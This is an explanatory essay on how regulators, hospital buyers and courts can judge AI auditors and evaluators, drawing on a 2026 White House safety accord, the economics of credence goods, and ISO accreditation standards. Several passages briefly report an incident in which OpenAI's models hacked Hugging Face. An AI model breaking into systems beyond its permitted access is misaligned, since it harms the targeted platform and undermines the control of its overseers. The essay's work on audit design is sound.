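# How non-expert institutions can select trustworthy AI auditors and evaluators

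## The selection problem and the institutions that face it

In an AI audit, an outside person or firm examines an AI system, or the company that builds it, and reports the findings to others, including regulators, courts, and companies that buy AI. Most of these recipients lack the staff to repeat the audit or judge whether the auditor did it well, so they have to decide whom to trust before they can use a report. Hospitals have the same problem with medical laboratories, and investors have it with accountants. It became pressing in AI during 2026, when developers promised outside audits before anyone had settled who was qualified to perform them.

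The main American case began on September 29, 2026, when President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, though a later White House statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the accord's four commitments, which the text calls layers and which apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the companies and the White House published some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

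| Layer | What each company undertakes | Dates agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
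| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Obtain an independent assessment of whether the controls work as intended | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

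Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also told reporters that the models' complexity makes it very hard to bring in outsiders to examine them. The accord's text leaves room for later laws, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

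None of the four layers sets criteria for who may serve as the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, made this the central complaint of an opinion article, arguing that the accord does not define a qualified assessor, explain what independence requires or set rules on conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the gap is real.

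The auditor's job is also unclear. In the September wording, reproduced in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outsider assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". In the December statement, carried in a Reuters report that appears as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". These are different tasks, because a company's controls can work as intended and still be too weak to make the model safe. The order of the deadlines is also a practical problem, since an auditor who starts on December 31 may spend the first month without the minimum standards to check against.

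### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, uses "third-party assessment" for several closely related activities in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. The differences between these activities matter to someone choosing an expert, as a hypothetical purchase shows. A hospital wants to buy an AI triage assistant, a program that reads the notes and vital signs of patients arriving in the emergency department and proposes how urgently each one needs a doctor.

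An evaluation tests how the assistant behaves. An outside evaluator might run the assistant on 2,000 past cases and report how often it ranked a heart attack as a minor complaint. An audit checks the vendor's claims, controls or legal compliance against stated criteria. If the vendor promises that a physician reviews every serious ranking error within two days, the auditor pulls a sample of those errors from the logs and checks whether physicians reviewed them in time. The auditor may also commission an evaluation as part of the audit.

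Certification is a third party's attestation that a product, person or management system meets a standard. The vendor might hold a certificate that its management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate gives the hospital some evidence about the vendor's procedures, but very little evidence about how well the triage assistant handles heart attacks. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal recognition that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a stated scope of work, meaning a list of particular tasks or methods. The accreditor examines the laboratory or certifier but not the triage assistant.

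These roles form a chain. The vendor is the auditee, the company being examined, and it supplies the system and the records. The evaluator or auditor uses them to produce a report. The accreditor, if there is one, vouches for the evaluator. The hospital is the relying party. It acts on the report, and its patients bear the consequences if the report is wrong. The hospital cannot tell whether the tool works, but it may find it easier to judge whether the evaluator is reliable, and whether the accreditor is. Each step away from the tool also loses information about it. For example, the evaluator may have tested last spring's version of the assistant, and the accreditor may have approved the evaluator for a different kind of software.

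Using the assistant will not quickly show the hospital whether the evaluator did good work. Suppose the assistant has a fault that leads it to rank one patient in 10,000 dangerously low. The hospital has about a 74% chance of not encountering the fault in its first 3,000 patients. If it does encounter the fault, it still cannot conclude that the evaluator was careless, because an honest test on 2,000 representative cases would miss a fault that rare about 82% of the time. Economists call a service like this, whose quality the customer cannot judge even after receiving it, a credence good.

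### What a relying party needs from an auditor

An auditor's report is trustworthy only if the auditor is competent, independent and diligent, and has access to the evidence. Strength in three of these does not make up for the lack of the fourth.

An auditor can be independent and careful but lack the competence the job requires. An accounting firm with no ties to the triage vendor receives and reviews every record it asks for, and confirms that the assistant ranked 96% of the test cases correctly. Nobody on the team thinks to ask whether the vendor trained the assistant on those same cases, which it did. The score therefore reflects memory as well as skill, and the report is misleading even though it is careful and honest. Desai's article makes a related distinction between technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and methods of attack, and assurance professionals, who know how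 to examine governance and controls. Neither background qualifies a person for the whole job. Even specialists have trouble, and CDT calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complains that many evaluations omit how often a model writes software with security holes, or how much its answers vary from prompt to prompt.

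An auditor is independent if it has no stake in what it finds. Desai gives the standard example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls and later assesses them. The firm may have ample skill, patience and access, but an unfavourable finding would reflect badly on its own work. Less clear-cut cases involve personal and professional ties more than contracts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is the spouse of Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

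Nothing in that account shows that the ties changed a finding, and an outsider would struggle to show whether they did. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community has always been small, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a strong point, but it is also why the problem is hard to fix. When few people have the skill, and most of them have worked for or alongside the companies being audited, a strict rule on independence leaves fewer competent evaluators to choose from. Some proposals seem designed to get around this. Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. These reviewers would be highly skilled and have no wish to flatter, but as competitors they would have their own interest in the result. Curi noted that some observers think the rivalry makes the idea unlikely to happen.

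An auditor can be skilled, independent and have full access, yet fail to examine the evidence properly. If the triage vendor's logs hold 5,000 ranking errors, for example, the auditor might open 20 of them, find the promised physician reviews, and fill the rest of the report with last year's text. This failure of diligence is probably the hardest of the four to detect from the report itself, because a lazy report and a thorough one can reach the same conclusion in the same words. Price competition makes the problem worse if customers cannot tell the two apart. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion piece by an auditor of technology companies, argues that a credible audit market would protect auditors who do the work properly from rivals who undercut them. The writer has a commercial interest in such protection, but the incentive to do less work is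 easy to believe, since most of an audit's cost is the auditor's time and a client who only needs the certificate has little reason to pay for more of it.

Access differs from the rest because the auditee controls it. Suppose the hospital finds an evaluator that is expert, thorough and unconnected to the vendor, but the vendor gives it only a demonstration account. The evaluator cannot see the error logs or tell whether the demonstration runs the version the hospital will get. A contract or a law has to secure fuller access, because choosing the evaluator more carefully cannot. Failing that, the evaluator has to state the limit prominently and the hospital has to read it. Control over access can also weaken independence, since an auditee that can withdraw access next year has leverage over the auditor even if no money changes hands. Desai's article lists both sufficient evidence and the freedom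 to report unfavourable findings as requirements for an evaluator.

### Who audits AI now

AI auditors and evaluators come from several fields. METR and other non-profits test what frontier models can do and investigate incidents. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives regard this group as too close to the leading developers. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run their own tests. Booz Allen and many other contractors and startups evaluate systems for clients. Schellman and similar firms come from cybersecurity assessment, and bring habits of sampling, documentation and quality review that they developed for other kinds of system. Accountants and certification schemes have begun to combine their products. The AICPA, the professional body of American certified public accountants, now has a joint offering with AIUC, the organisation behind AIUC-1,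 a certification for AI agents. The offering pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of accountant's report on a company's security and related controls, and includes technical retesting every quarter. No common entry requirement covers all these groups, and a report from one may cover questions that another would not consider.

### Regulators, buyers and courts

Under the accord, the audited company picks its auditor, and the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's board. Outside institutions, which are in quite different positions from one another, have to decide how much weight to give the result or find their own expert.

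A regulator acts before harm occurs and for a whole market. It can set entry rules, as California does by providing for state-designated auditors and EU member states do by designating bodies to assess regulated products. Unlike a hospital, it can in principle compel access. Its mistakes also affect more people. If the rules are too loose, every buyer is exposed to bad auditors, and if they are too strict, the few approved firms may have more work than they can do well.

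A government can also try to evaluate models itself. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give US national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The agencies gained no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By September the framework behind the order was still unpublished, and a group of policy advocates wrote to the president asking for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Government testing may spare the government from choosing an outside expert, but everyone else then has to trust the government's testers, which is hard to do without seeing the criteria they use.

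The buyer's problem is narrower. A hospital needs to judge only one product, and it can decline to buy it. It may hire its own evaluator, but more often it will read a report that the vendor commissioned. Desai advises such a reader to find out who the assessors were, how well their skills fitted the job, and which safeguards they did and did not examine. The exclusions deserve the most attention, because a hurried reader can mistake a favourable report on data security for an endorsement of the triage rankings, which nobody tested. A large hospital group might insist on better evidence before buying, but a small clinic probably has to accept the report as it is.

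Courts become involved after the harm has occurred, when they must settle a particular dispute with experts whom the opposing sides have chosen and paid. For example, Duball reported that an advocacy organisation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face incident. They allege a breach of California's computer-fraud statute, and argue that it is not a sufficient defence that the model acted autonomously. If the case reaches a contested hearing on the facts, each side can call specialists on what the model did and what precautions would have stopped it, and a judge or jury with no training in the subject will have to choose between their accounts. California law also allows the judge to appoint a neutral expert, but judges seldom do, so the court will probably depend on the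 parties' specialists. It can at least order the parties to produce evidence and let each side's lawyers question the other's expert.

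## What a layperson can infer about an expert

A hospital that cannot check an evaluator's work can still collect evidence about the evaluator. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined what evidence a layperson can use, and how much it can show, when two self-described experts contradict each other and the layperson has no opinion on the subject worth relying on. Goldman argued that someone who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have grounds for thinking that the expert has good ones, or better ones than a rival has. He was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts blind.

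Goldman listed five sources of grounds for trusting one expert over another: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" who assess expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman's paper does not discuss AI, and most of the five are weaker for AI evaluators than for the doctors and astronomers in its examples.

### Arguments and agreement

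In Goldman's terms, an expert's argument mixes exoteric statements, which a layperson can check, with esoteric ones, which only specialists can check. If an evaluator reports that the triage assistant ranked a patient with crushing chest pain as a minor complaint, the hospital's doctors can look at the case and see the error. But if the evaluator reports that it tried hard to provoke such errors and found none, the hospital cannot easily judge whether it tried hard enough. Favourable reports are the hardest for a layperson to assess because they depend mostly on claims about effort and method.

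A layperson can also watch how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection while the rival leaves some unanswered, Goldman thinks the layperson may cautiously infer that the rival knows less. Quick, polished answers are a much weaker sign of expertise, because experts can pay for coaching. Both signs require a debate, but a hospital usually reads a single report with nobody arguing against it. It could create a debate by paying another evaluator to criticise the report and sending the criticisms to the report's author for a reply. In court, a debate happens automatically, although the witnesses may have had coaching.

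Agreement among experts looks like firmer ground, but Goldman proves that it can be worth nothing. Suppose that half of all models are safe to release, and that evaluator X clears 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. A clearance from X raises the chance that a model is safe from 50% to 75%, because X is three times as likely to clear a safe model as an unsafe one. When evaluator Y clears the same model, the strength of the combined evidence is the product of two ratios:

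[P(X clears | safe) ÷ P(X clears | unsafe)] × [P(Y clears | X cleared, safe) ÷ P(Y clears | X cleared, unsafe)]

If Y is as accurate as X and makes its errors independently, Y's ratio is also 3, and the chance that the model is safe rises to 90%. If Y repeats whatever X concludes, Y's ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 75%, however many more evaluators do the same. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, but is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

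John Pollock, also a philosopher, suggested to Goldman that a layperson may assume experts are independent until some evidence counts against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field commonly take ideas from the same third parties even if they never influence each other directly. His caution seems to suit AI evaluation, where the field is so small that two evaluators may well run the same public benchmark and both miss any flaw it cannot detect. A second evaluator's clearance does add evidence if that evaluator writes its own tests or seriously tries to break the first evaluator's reasoning. A relying party can ask about either without understanding the tests.

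### What a credential is worth

Goldman treats degrees, professional accreditations and ratings as a kind of agreement, because the body that awards them vouches for the holder's methods and knowledge. Laboratory accreditation is an organised form of this vouching. Its value to a layperson depends on how well the accrediting body separates good laboratories from bad ones.

Suppose 200 firms offer AI evaluations and half of them are competent. If a certifier passes 95% of the competent firms and 60% of the incompetent ones, 155 firms hold its certificate, and 95 of them are competent. A layperson who learns that a firm is certified should then raise their confidence in its competence from 50% to about 61%. If the certifier passes only 5% of the incompetent firms, 100 firms hold the certificate, 95 of them are competent, and the layperson's confidence should rise to 95%. The certifier passes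 the same number of competent firms in both cases, so the certificate is more informative in the second case only because the certifier rejects more incompetent firms.

But a high refusal rate is not enough. A certifier that rejected 40% of applicants at random would leave confidence at 50%, so the layperson also needs to know why applicants failed. The absence of a lenient certificate has some use as a warning, because only 5 of the 45 firms without one, or about 11%, are competent. The initial share of competent firms also matters a great deal in a new field. If only one firm in ten were competent, even the strict certificate would raise confidence to just 68%. A layperson will rarely know these percentages, because measuring them requires an independent way to tell competent firms from incompetent ones.

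### Interests and track records

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than their skill. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A reader should discount a favourable company-funded report, because such reports so seldom come out unfavourable. This holds even if the sponsors did not bend the findings, since the gap could also arise from companies paying for studies of drugs that already looked promising. By the same reasoning, unfavourable findings from an auditor paid by the developer deserve particular attention.

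A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect than an individual's. Goldman gives the example of a research community that exaggerates the strength of its evidence to outsiders to attract funding. AI evaluators could understate risks if they hope for jobs or contracts with developers, or overstate them if they raise money by warning about the dangers of AI. Consulting more evaluators will not correct a bias they all share.

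Goldman thinks that track records may be the best source of evidence about an expert, because laypeople can sometimes check a claim later that only experts could assess when it was made. Few people can calculate the date of a solar eclipse a century ahead, but on the day anyone in the right place can see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell that the car runs again. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, when there were many possible wrong answers, must know something that the layperson does not.

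An AI evaluator's track record is better evidence of its skill at finding flaws than of its reliability in clearing models. An evaluator can often demonstrate a flaw it claims to have found, so a record of confirmed discoveries is good evidence of skill. It has no comparable way to confirm that a model it cleared is safe. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the models cleared by a careless evaluator goes on to cause a visible catastrophe, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a careful evaluator. After 20 clearances, the careless evaluator has a 98% chance of a spotless record and the careful one has a 99.8% chance. A layperson who initially thought an evaluator was 50% likely to be careful should still put the probability at about 50% after seeing a spotless record. Even if the failure rates were 2% and 0.5%, the spotless record would raise that probability only to about 58%.

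An auditor's track record is hard to judge, partly because the flaws it missed can stay hidden. Users may never enter the prompt that triggers a dangerous behaviour, or a hospital may blame a bad outcome on the patient's condition. Warnings are also hard to score, because a developer that acts on one prevents the failure that would have proved it right. And models change quickly, so a good record with last year's systems may not predict performance on new ones. Proficiency tests partly solve these problems by testing auditors on items to which the organiser already knows the answers.

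Goldman hoped that a few experts with proven records could vouch for their trainees and for other experts, which would give laypeople a reason to trust credentials. AI evaluation has few such records, so the competence of its meta-experts may be as uncertain as that of the firms they appraise.

### How bad evaluators can drive out good ones

Competition may fail to pick out good evaluators for laypeople who cannot do so themselves, even though it does this for restaurants. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea of credence goods to explain this kind of failure in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, and Chiu and Karni (2020) restate the argument in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*. The seller knows what the customer needs, the customer does not, and it is cheaper for one firm to both diagnose the problem and fix it. The seller can then prescribe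 more than the customer needs. Chiu and Karni cite a Swiss finding that the general population had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives, which suggests that surgeons sell fewer operations to people who can judge the advice.

AI auditors can also oversell, for instance by finding gaps in a developer's controls and offering to fill them, but the greater danger for a relying party is probably that they do too little. Economists usually explain how poor sellers displace good ones with George Akerlof's 1970 argument about hidden quality. Suppose a careful evaluation costs $100,000 and is worth $150,000 to a hospital, while a careless one costs $20,000 and is worth $30,000. If the hospital cannot tell them apart and thinks each equally likely, it will pay at most the average value, $90,000. Careful evaluators cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave or become careless.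 Once hospitals realise this, they will pay only $30,000, and only careless evaluators will remain.

Customers of many goods learn from experience which sellers are good and go back to them, which limits the damage bad sellers can do. But customers may never learn this about the sellers of a credence good, because its quality is hard to judge even after they have used it.

Theorists disagree about how far competition can prevent fraud by experts. Chiu and Karni modelled two competing suppliers whose customers can seek a second opinion at a cost, and found no equilibrium free of fraud. They also cite earlier models in which suppliers are honest under certain conditions, such as when customers are all alike and can verify the service they received. The answer seems to depend on institutional details, which experimenters can vary.

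### An experiment on liability and reputation

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a laboratory market in which 936 students played for money. Each group of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds. In each round a buyer had a 50% chance of needing an expensive service and otherwise needed a cheap one. Only the seller learned which one the buyer needed. The expensive service cost the seller 6 points and the cheap one 2. A service that met the buyer's need was worth 10 points to the buyer, and one that didn't was worth nothing. A buyer who declined to trade received 1.6 points.

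The experiment tested all 16 combinations of four conditions, each either present or absent. Under liability, the seller had to provide a service that met the buyer's need. Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the service provided, though it might still be the wrong one. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among four sellers after seeing their prices. Standard theory implied that either liability or verifiability would be enough to make the market efficient, and that trade would collapse if liability, verifiability and competition were all absent.

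| Conditions in force | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Buyers needing the expensive service who got the cheap one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 14% | 64% |
| Verifiability, reputation and competition | 93% | 46% | 36% |
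| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible by design |

Liability made by far the largest difference. Verifiability alone had almost no effect, which is a problem for buyers who rely on itemised reports. A hospital may be able to confirm that an evaluator ran the 2,000 cases on its invoice but still not know whether the job required 20,000. Competition cut prices and drew in more buyers, but it did not make sellers more honest, and the service stayed poor. With no safeguards in force, buyers earned 1.0 point a round on average, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. Incentives do not fully explain how sellers behaved, since 27% of the sellers in that condition gave the right service every time.

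The experiment probably overstates how well liability would work for AI audits. The rules of the game made inadequate service impossible, whereas real liability works only if somebody discovers the failure and can prove it. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that strict liability is hard to impose where courts cannot verify the outcome. Liability also raised the average price buyers paid from 7.1 to 7.8 points.

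The weak effect of reputation in the experiment should also be interpreted carefully. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller, whereas relying parties could pool their experience of an AI evaluator. But the buyers also saw their earnings after every round and could tell when a service had been insufficient, whereas a hospital usually cannot tell when an evaluation was poor. Dulleck and colleagues note that earlier experiments found large reputation effects when buyers always detected cheating. Field evidence is also more encouraging. Rasch and Waibel (2015) analysed the German Automobile Association's checks on garages and found less overcharging where competition was more intense, and more at garages with little concern for their reputation. But the association had experts who could inspect the work, and AI evaluation would need similar inspections for reputation to have the same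 effect.

### Certifiers that profit by revealing little

A certifier could inspect products that buyers cannot inspect themselves, but its interests may differ from theirs. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier may profit most by disclosing only whether quality is above some minimal standard. *E-commerce, two-sided markets and info-mediation* (Gaudeul and Jullien, 2005) sets out the model step by step. Each seller knows the quality of its own product, while buyers know only how quality varies across the market. The certifier can measure quality exactly and cannot lie. It announces a fee and a disclosure rule, sellers decide whether to pay, and buyers then offer what they expect each product to be worth.

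Suppose the value of triage assistants to a hospital is spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and testing them costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier reports each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is $25,000. Vendors whose products are worth more than $50,000 will pay it. The others will sell without a certificate for $25,000, the average value of the uncertified products. Half the vendors pay, so the certifier earns an average of $12,500 for each vendor in the market.

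The certifier can earn four times as much by reporting only that a product is not worthless. If hospitals assume that any uncertified product is worthless, every vendor whose product has any value has to get the certificate. Certified products then sell for the overall average of $50,000, and the certifier can charge almost that much. Hospitals learn almost nothing, and a vendor whose product is worth $90,000 has to sell it for $50,000 and pay the certifier nearly all of that.

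This result depends on strong assumptions. Hospitals must assume that any vendor without a certificate is of the lowest quality, and Lizzeri had to show when a certifier can create that belief. Gaudeul and Jullien describe later models in which buyers have some information of their own or dislike risk, and the certifier reveals more. Sellers must also know their own quality. In *How to Sell Hard Information*, Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues (2020) point out that a certifier in Lizzeri's setting would earn nothing from sellers who did not, because declining a test would no longer suggest low quality. AI developers probably fall somewhere in between, since they know more about their models than buyers do but can still be surprised by them. Haghpanah and colleagues also show that a certifier can profit from uninformed sellers if sellers may hide bad scores and buyers cannot tell whether a seller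 hid a score or was never tested. They conclude that the size and profits of a certification industry do not show that it benefits anyone other than the certifiers.

Certification may still raise quality if sellers can choose how good to make their products, which Lizzeri's original model does not let them do. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier then gives sellers a reason to improve, although quality remains lower than it would be if buyers were fully informed.

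A coarse certificate is not always a sign of exploitation. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) reports that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, typically keep the exact results confidential. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) shows that less precise certificates can leave a market better informed, because certifiers charge less for them and more sellers take part. Its example is Energy Star, an American energy-efficiency label with only a few grades, which covers 96% of the dishwasher market. Credit ratings have about 20 grades, but only about half of US municipal bonds are rated. For a layperson choosing an AI auditor, a simple pass mark is acceptable if enough weak firms fail to earn it.

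Competition between certifiers sharply changes Lizzeri's result and can lead to full disclosure. The vendor with the $90,000 product would switch to a rival certifier that reported the product's true value, and competition also lowers fees. But this assumes certifiers cannot lie and buyers notice which certifier reveals more. Gaudeul and Jullien discuss certifiers that might take bribes and find that fear of losing future business can keep them honest if buyers eventually detect the lie. Buyers of a credence good may not detect it. If hospitals then accept all certificates as equally good, weaker vendors will look for the least demanding certifier.

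Vendors may also choose which evidence to show. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (2026) studies a certifier that splits its information into pieces, so the seller can disclose some and withhold others. Similarly, an AI developer could commission separate assessments of cyber, biological and privacy risks and publish only the favourable ones. An institution relying on these assessments should therefore ask for a list of every assessment the developer commissioned, including any it stopped early.

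## How accreditation works and what it proves

A layperson learns little from a certificate if the body that issues it rarely refuses anyone. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which an outside body visits the laboratory or certifier, watches it work and decides what it is competent to do. Governments and companies rely on accreditation for food laboratories, lift inspectors and the firms that certify factories, and accreditors have begun to extend it to AI.

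### From application to renewal

Suppose the evaluator from the triage example wants accreditation as a testing laboratory. It has to propose a specific scope rather than apply for accreditation in "AI" as a whole. The scope might be a single test that measures, by a named method, how often a triage program ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint when it reads English-language notes. The accreditor then reads the laboratory's documents, including its test methods, staff training records and conflict-of-interest rules, and returns the application if there are obvious gaps.

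Next, a team visits the applicant. The lead assessor knows the standard, and the technical assessors do similar work themselves, often at another laboratory. They interview staff, trace finished reports back to the raw data, and watch staff carry out tests, which accreditors call witnessing. If the applicant is a certifier, the assessors watch its auditors conduct an audit at a client's premises. Witnessing is probably the hardest step to fake, because a laboratory can copy a competitor's manual but its staff still have to run the test in front of someone who knows how to do it.

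The assessors list every departure from the standard, and the applicant has to find the cause of each one, fix it and send evidence of the fix. People at the accreditor who took no part in the visit then decide whether to grant accreditation, and the accreditor publishes the scope. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors, an accreditation runs for at most five years before a full reassessment, and assessors normally return at least every two years. If they find serious faults, the accreditor can suspend or withdraw the whole accreditation or just the part of the scope that the faults affect.

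The UK's national accreditor, UKAS, has done much of this with firms that certify how companies manage AI. It set up a technical committee to define good practice, hired specialists, and witnessed audits in the UK, the US, China and India. By September 2025, seven certifiers, including Schellman, were close to completing the process, and 12 more had applications under way. UKAS also said that the certifiers in this phase would help shape how it applied the accreditation standard to AI. This is hard to avoid in a new field, where the applicants have much of the expertise, but it means that the first applicants helped decide how they would be assessed.

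Even a well-run assessment has limits. Assessors see only a sample of the work, usually on dates the laboratory knows in advance. Their judgment also depends on how developed the science is. A chemist assessing a water laboratory can compare its method with published ones that many other laboratories have tried, but an assessor of AI evaluators often has nothing similar. Accreditation may then show that the evaluator follows its own method consistently, but not that the method measures anything important.

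### Who checks the accreditor

An accreditor could be as lax as a bad certifier, so other accreditors examine it. A team from accreditors in other countries checks it against ISO/IEC 17011, reads its files and observes its assessments. An accreditor that passes this peer evaluation can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent.

The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to run these arrangements for laboratories, inspection and organisers of proficiency tests, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran them for certifiers, according to IAAC's *International and Regional Accreditation Cooperations*. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit registered in New Zealand, took over from both on January 1, 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies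 International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Six regional groups continue to support the peer evaluations, and accreditations under the old arrangements remain valid during the changeover. A hospital can check whether an unfamiliar accreditor has signed the new arrangement, and for which kinds of accreditation.

The chain ends with accreditors judging one another. They have a reason to be strict, because one lax member devalues every other member's accreditations, but they also have a reason to be lenient, because a team that fails a colleague may later be assessed by that colleague's team. Their agreement is also less independent than it looks, in Goldman's sense, because they share standards, training and vocabulary. EU law gives each member state a single national accreditor, which makes it hard for a laboratory to shop around for an easy one, while in the United States several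 accreditors compete.

### What each standard attests

A supplier that calls itself "ISO accredited" has told a buyer very little until it gives the number of the standard.

| Standard | Who holds the accreditation | What the holder is competent to do | Example from the triage purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Carry out the listed tests and produce valid results | A laboratory measures how often the assistant ranks heart attacks too low |
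| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine an item or installation and judge whether it meets requirements | An inspector examines whether the hospital installed the assistant as specified |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit how an organisation runs itself | A certifier audits how the vendor manages AI |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Decide whether a product meets a standard | A certifier approves the assistant itself against a standard for triage software |
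| ISO/IEC 17024 | Certifiers of persons | Examine people's competence fairly | An examining body certifies the individual auditor |

Laboratory accreditation and product certification are most directly relevant to whether the assistant works. But accreditation is evidence of general competence, and that evidence can be years old. *Quantitative Metrics for Performance Monitoring of Software Code Analysis Accredited Testing Laboratories* points out that comparisons between laboratories show how well they perform now, which is why ISO/IEC 17025 requires them, often as proficiency tests.

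A certificate for a person is easier to get. TRECCERT, a certification company, offers a lead auditor certificate for AI management systems at a standard price of €699, with an online examination available on demand. ANAB, the largest North American accreditor, has accredited TRECCERT for this certificate. The accreditation is evidence that the examination is fair and relevant, but not that someone who passed has ever audited an AI company.

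Buyers can also mistake a laboratory's quality-management certificate for proof of competence. *Mutational Screening of BRCA1/2 Genes as a Predictive Factor for Therapeutic Response*, a guide to genetic testing by Spanish pathologists and oncologists, explains that a laboratory with a certified quality-management system has procedures, document control and internal audits, but has not necessarily shown that it can produce valid results. The certificate that AI vendors now advertise is also for management systems.

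### ISO/IEC 42001 and the people who audit against it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to develop, provide or use AI. An auditor checks, for instance, whether the triage vendor has made somebody responsible for AI risks, assessed those risks, chosen controls and followed them. A 42001 certificate therefore covers how a company manages AI, not how a model behaves.

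Marketing can blur the difference between validating AI tools and validating how an organisation manages them. BSI, the British standards body, sells both the 42001 standard and certification against it. It announced that its certification helps organisations show that they build and run AI "ethically, transparently, and with robust governance" (BSI, 2026). In an earlier announcement, it cited a survey in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them (BSI, 2025). Most of those leaders probably meant validation of the tools themselves, but a 42001 audit validates the management around them.

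The 2025 announcement introduced ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the certifiers themselves. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers, and said that hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers. BSI has something to gain from stricter entry, as Schellman does, but the standard's requirements are specific enough to exclude some firms. Under ISO/IEC (2025), each auditor needs:

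- a university-level education or equivalent training;
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a minimum of one year's work connected with AI;
- 24 hours of training that covers AI management audits;
- recent, supervised experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten audit days or three audits.

One year of AI-related work is little preparation for auditing a frontier model developer. The standard partly compensates by requiring the team as a whole to understand the client's technology, including machine learning, and to be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the management system that failed. Experienced team leaders are also scarce. A team leader must normally have worked under an auditor who has done at least three 42001 audits, but during a transition of up to two years after 2025, three information-security audits can count instead.

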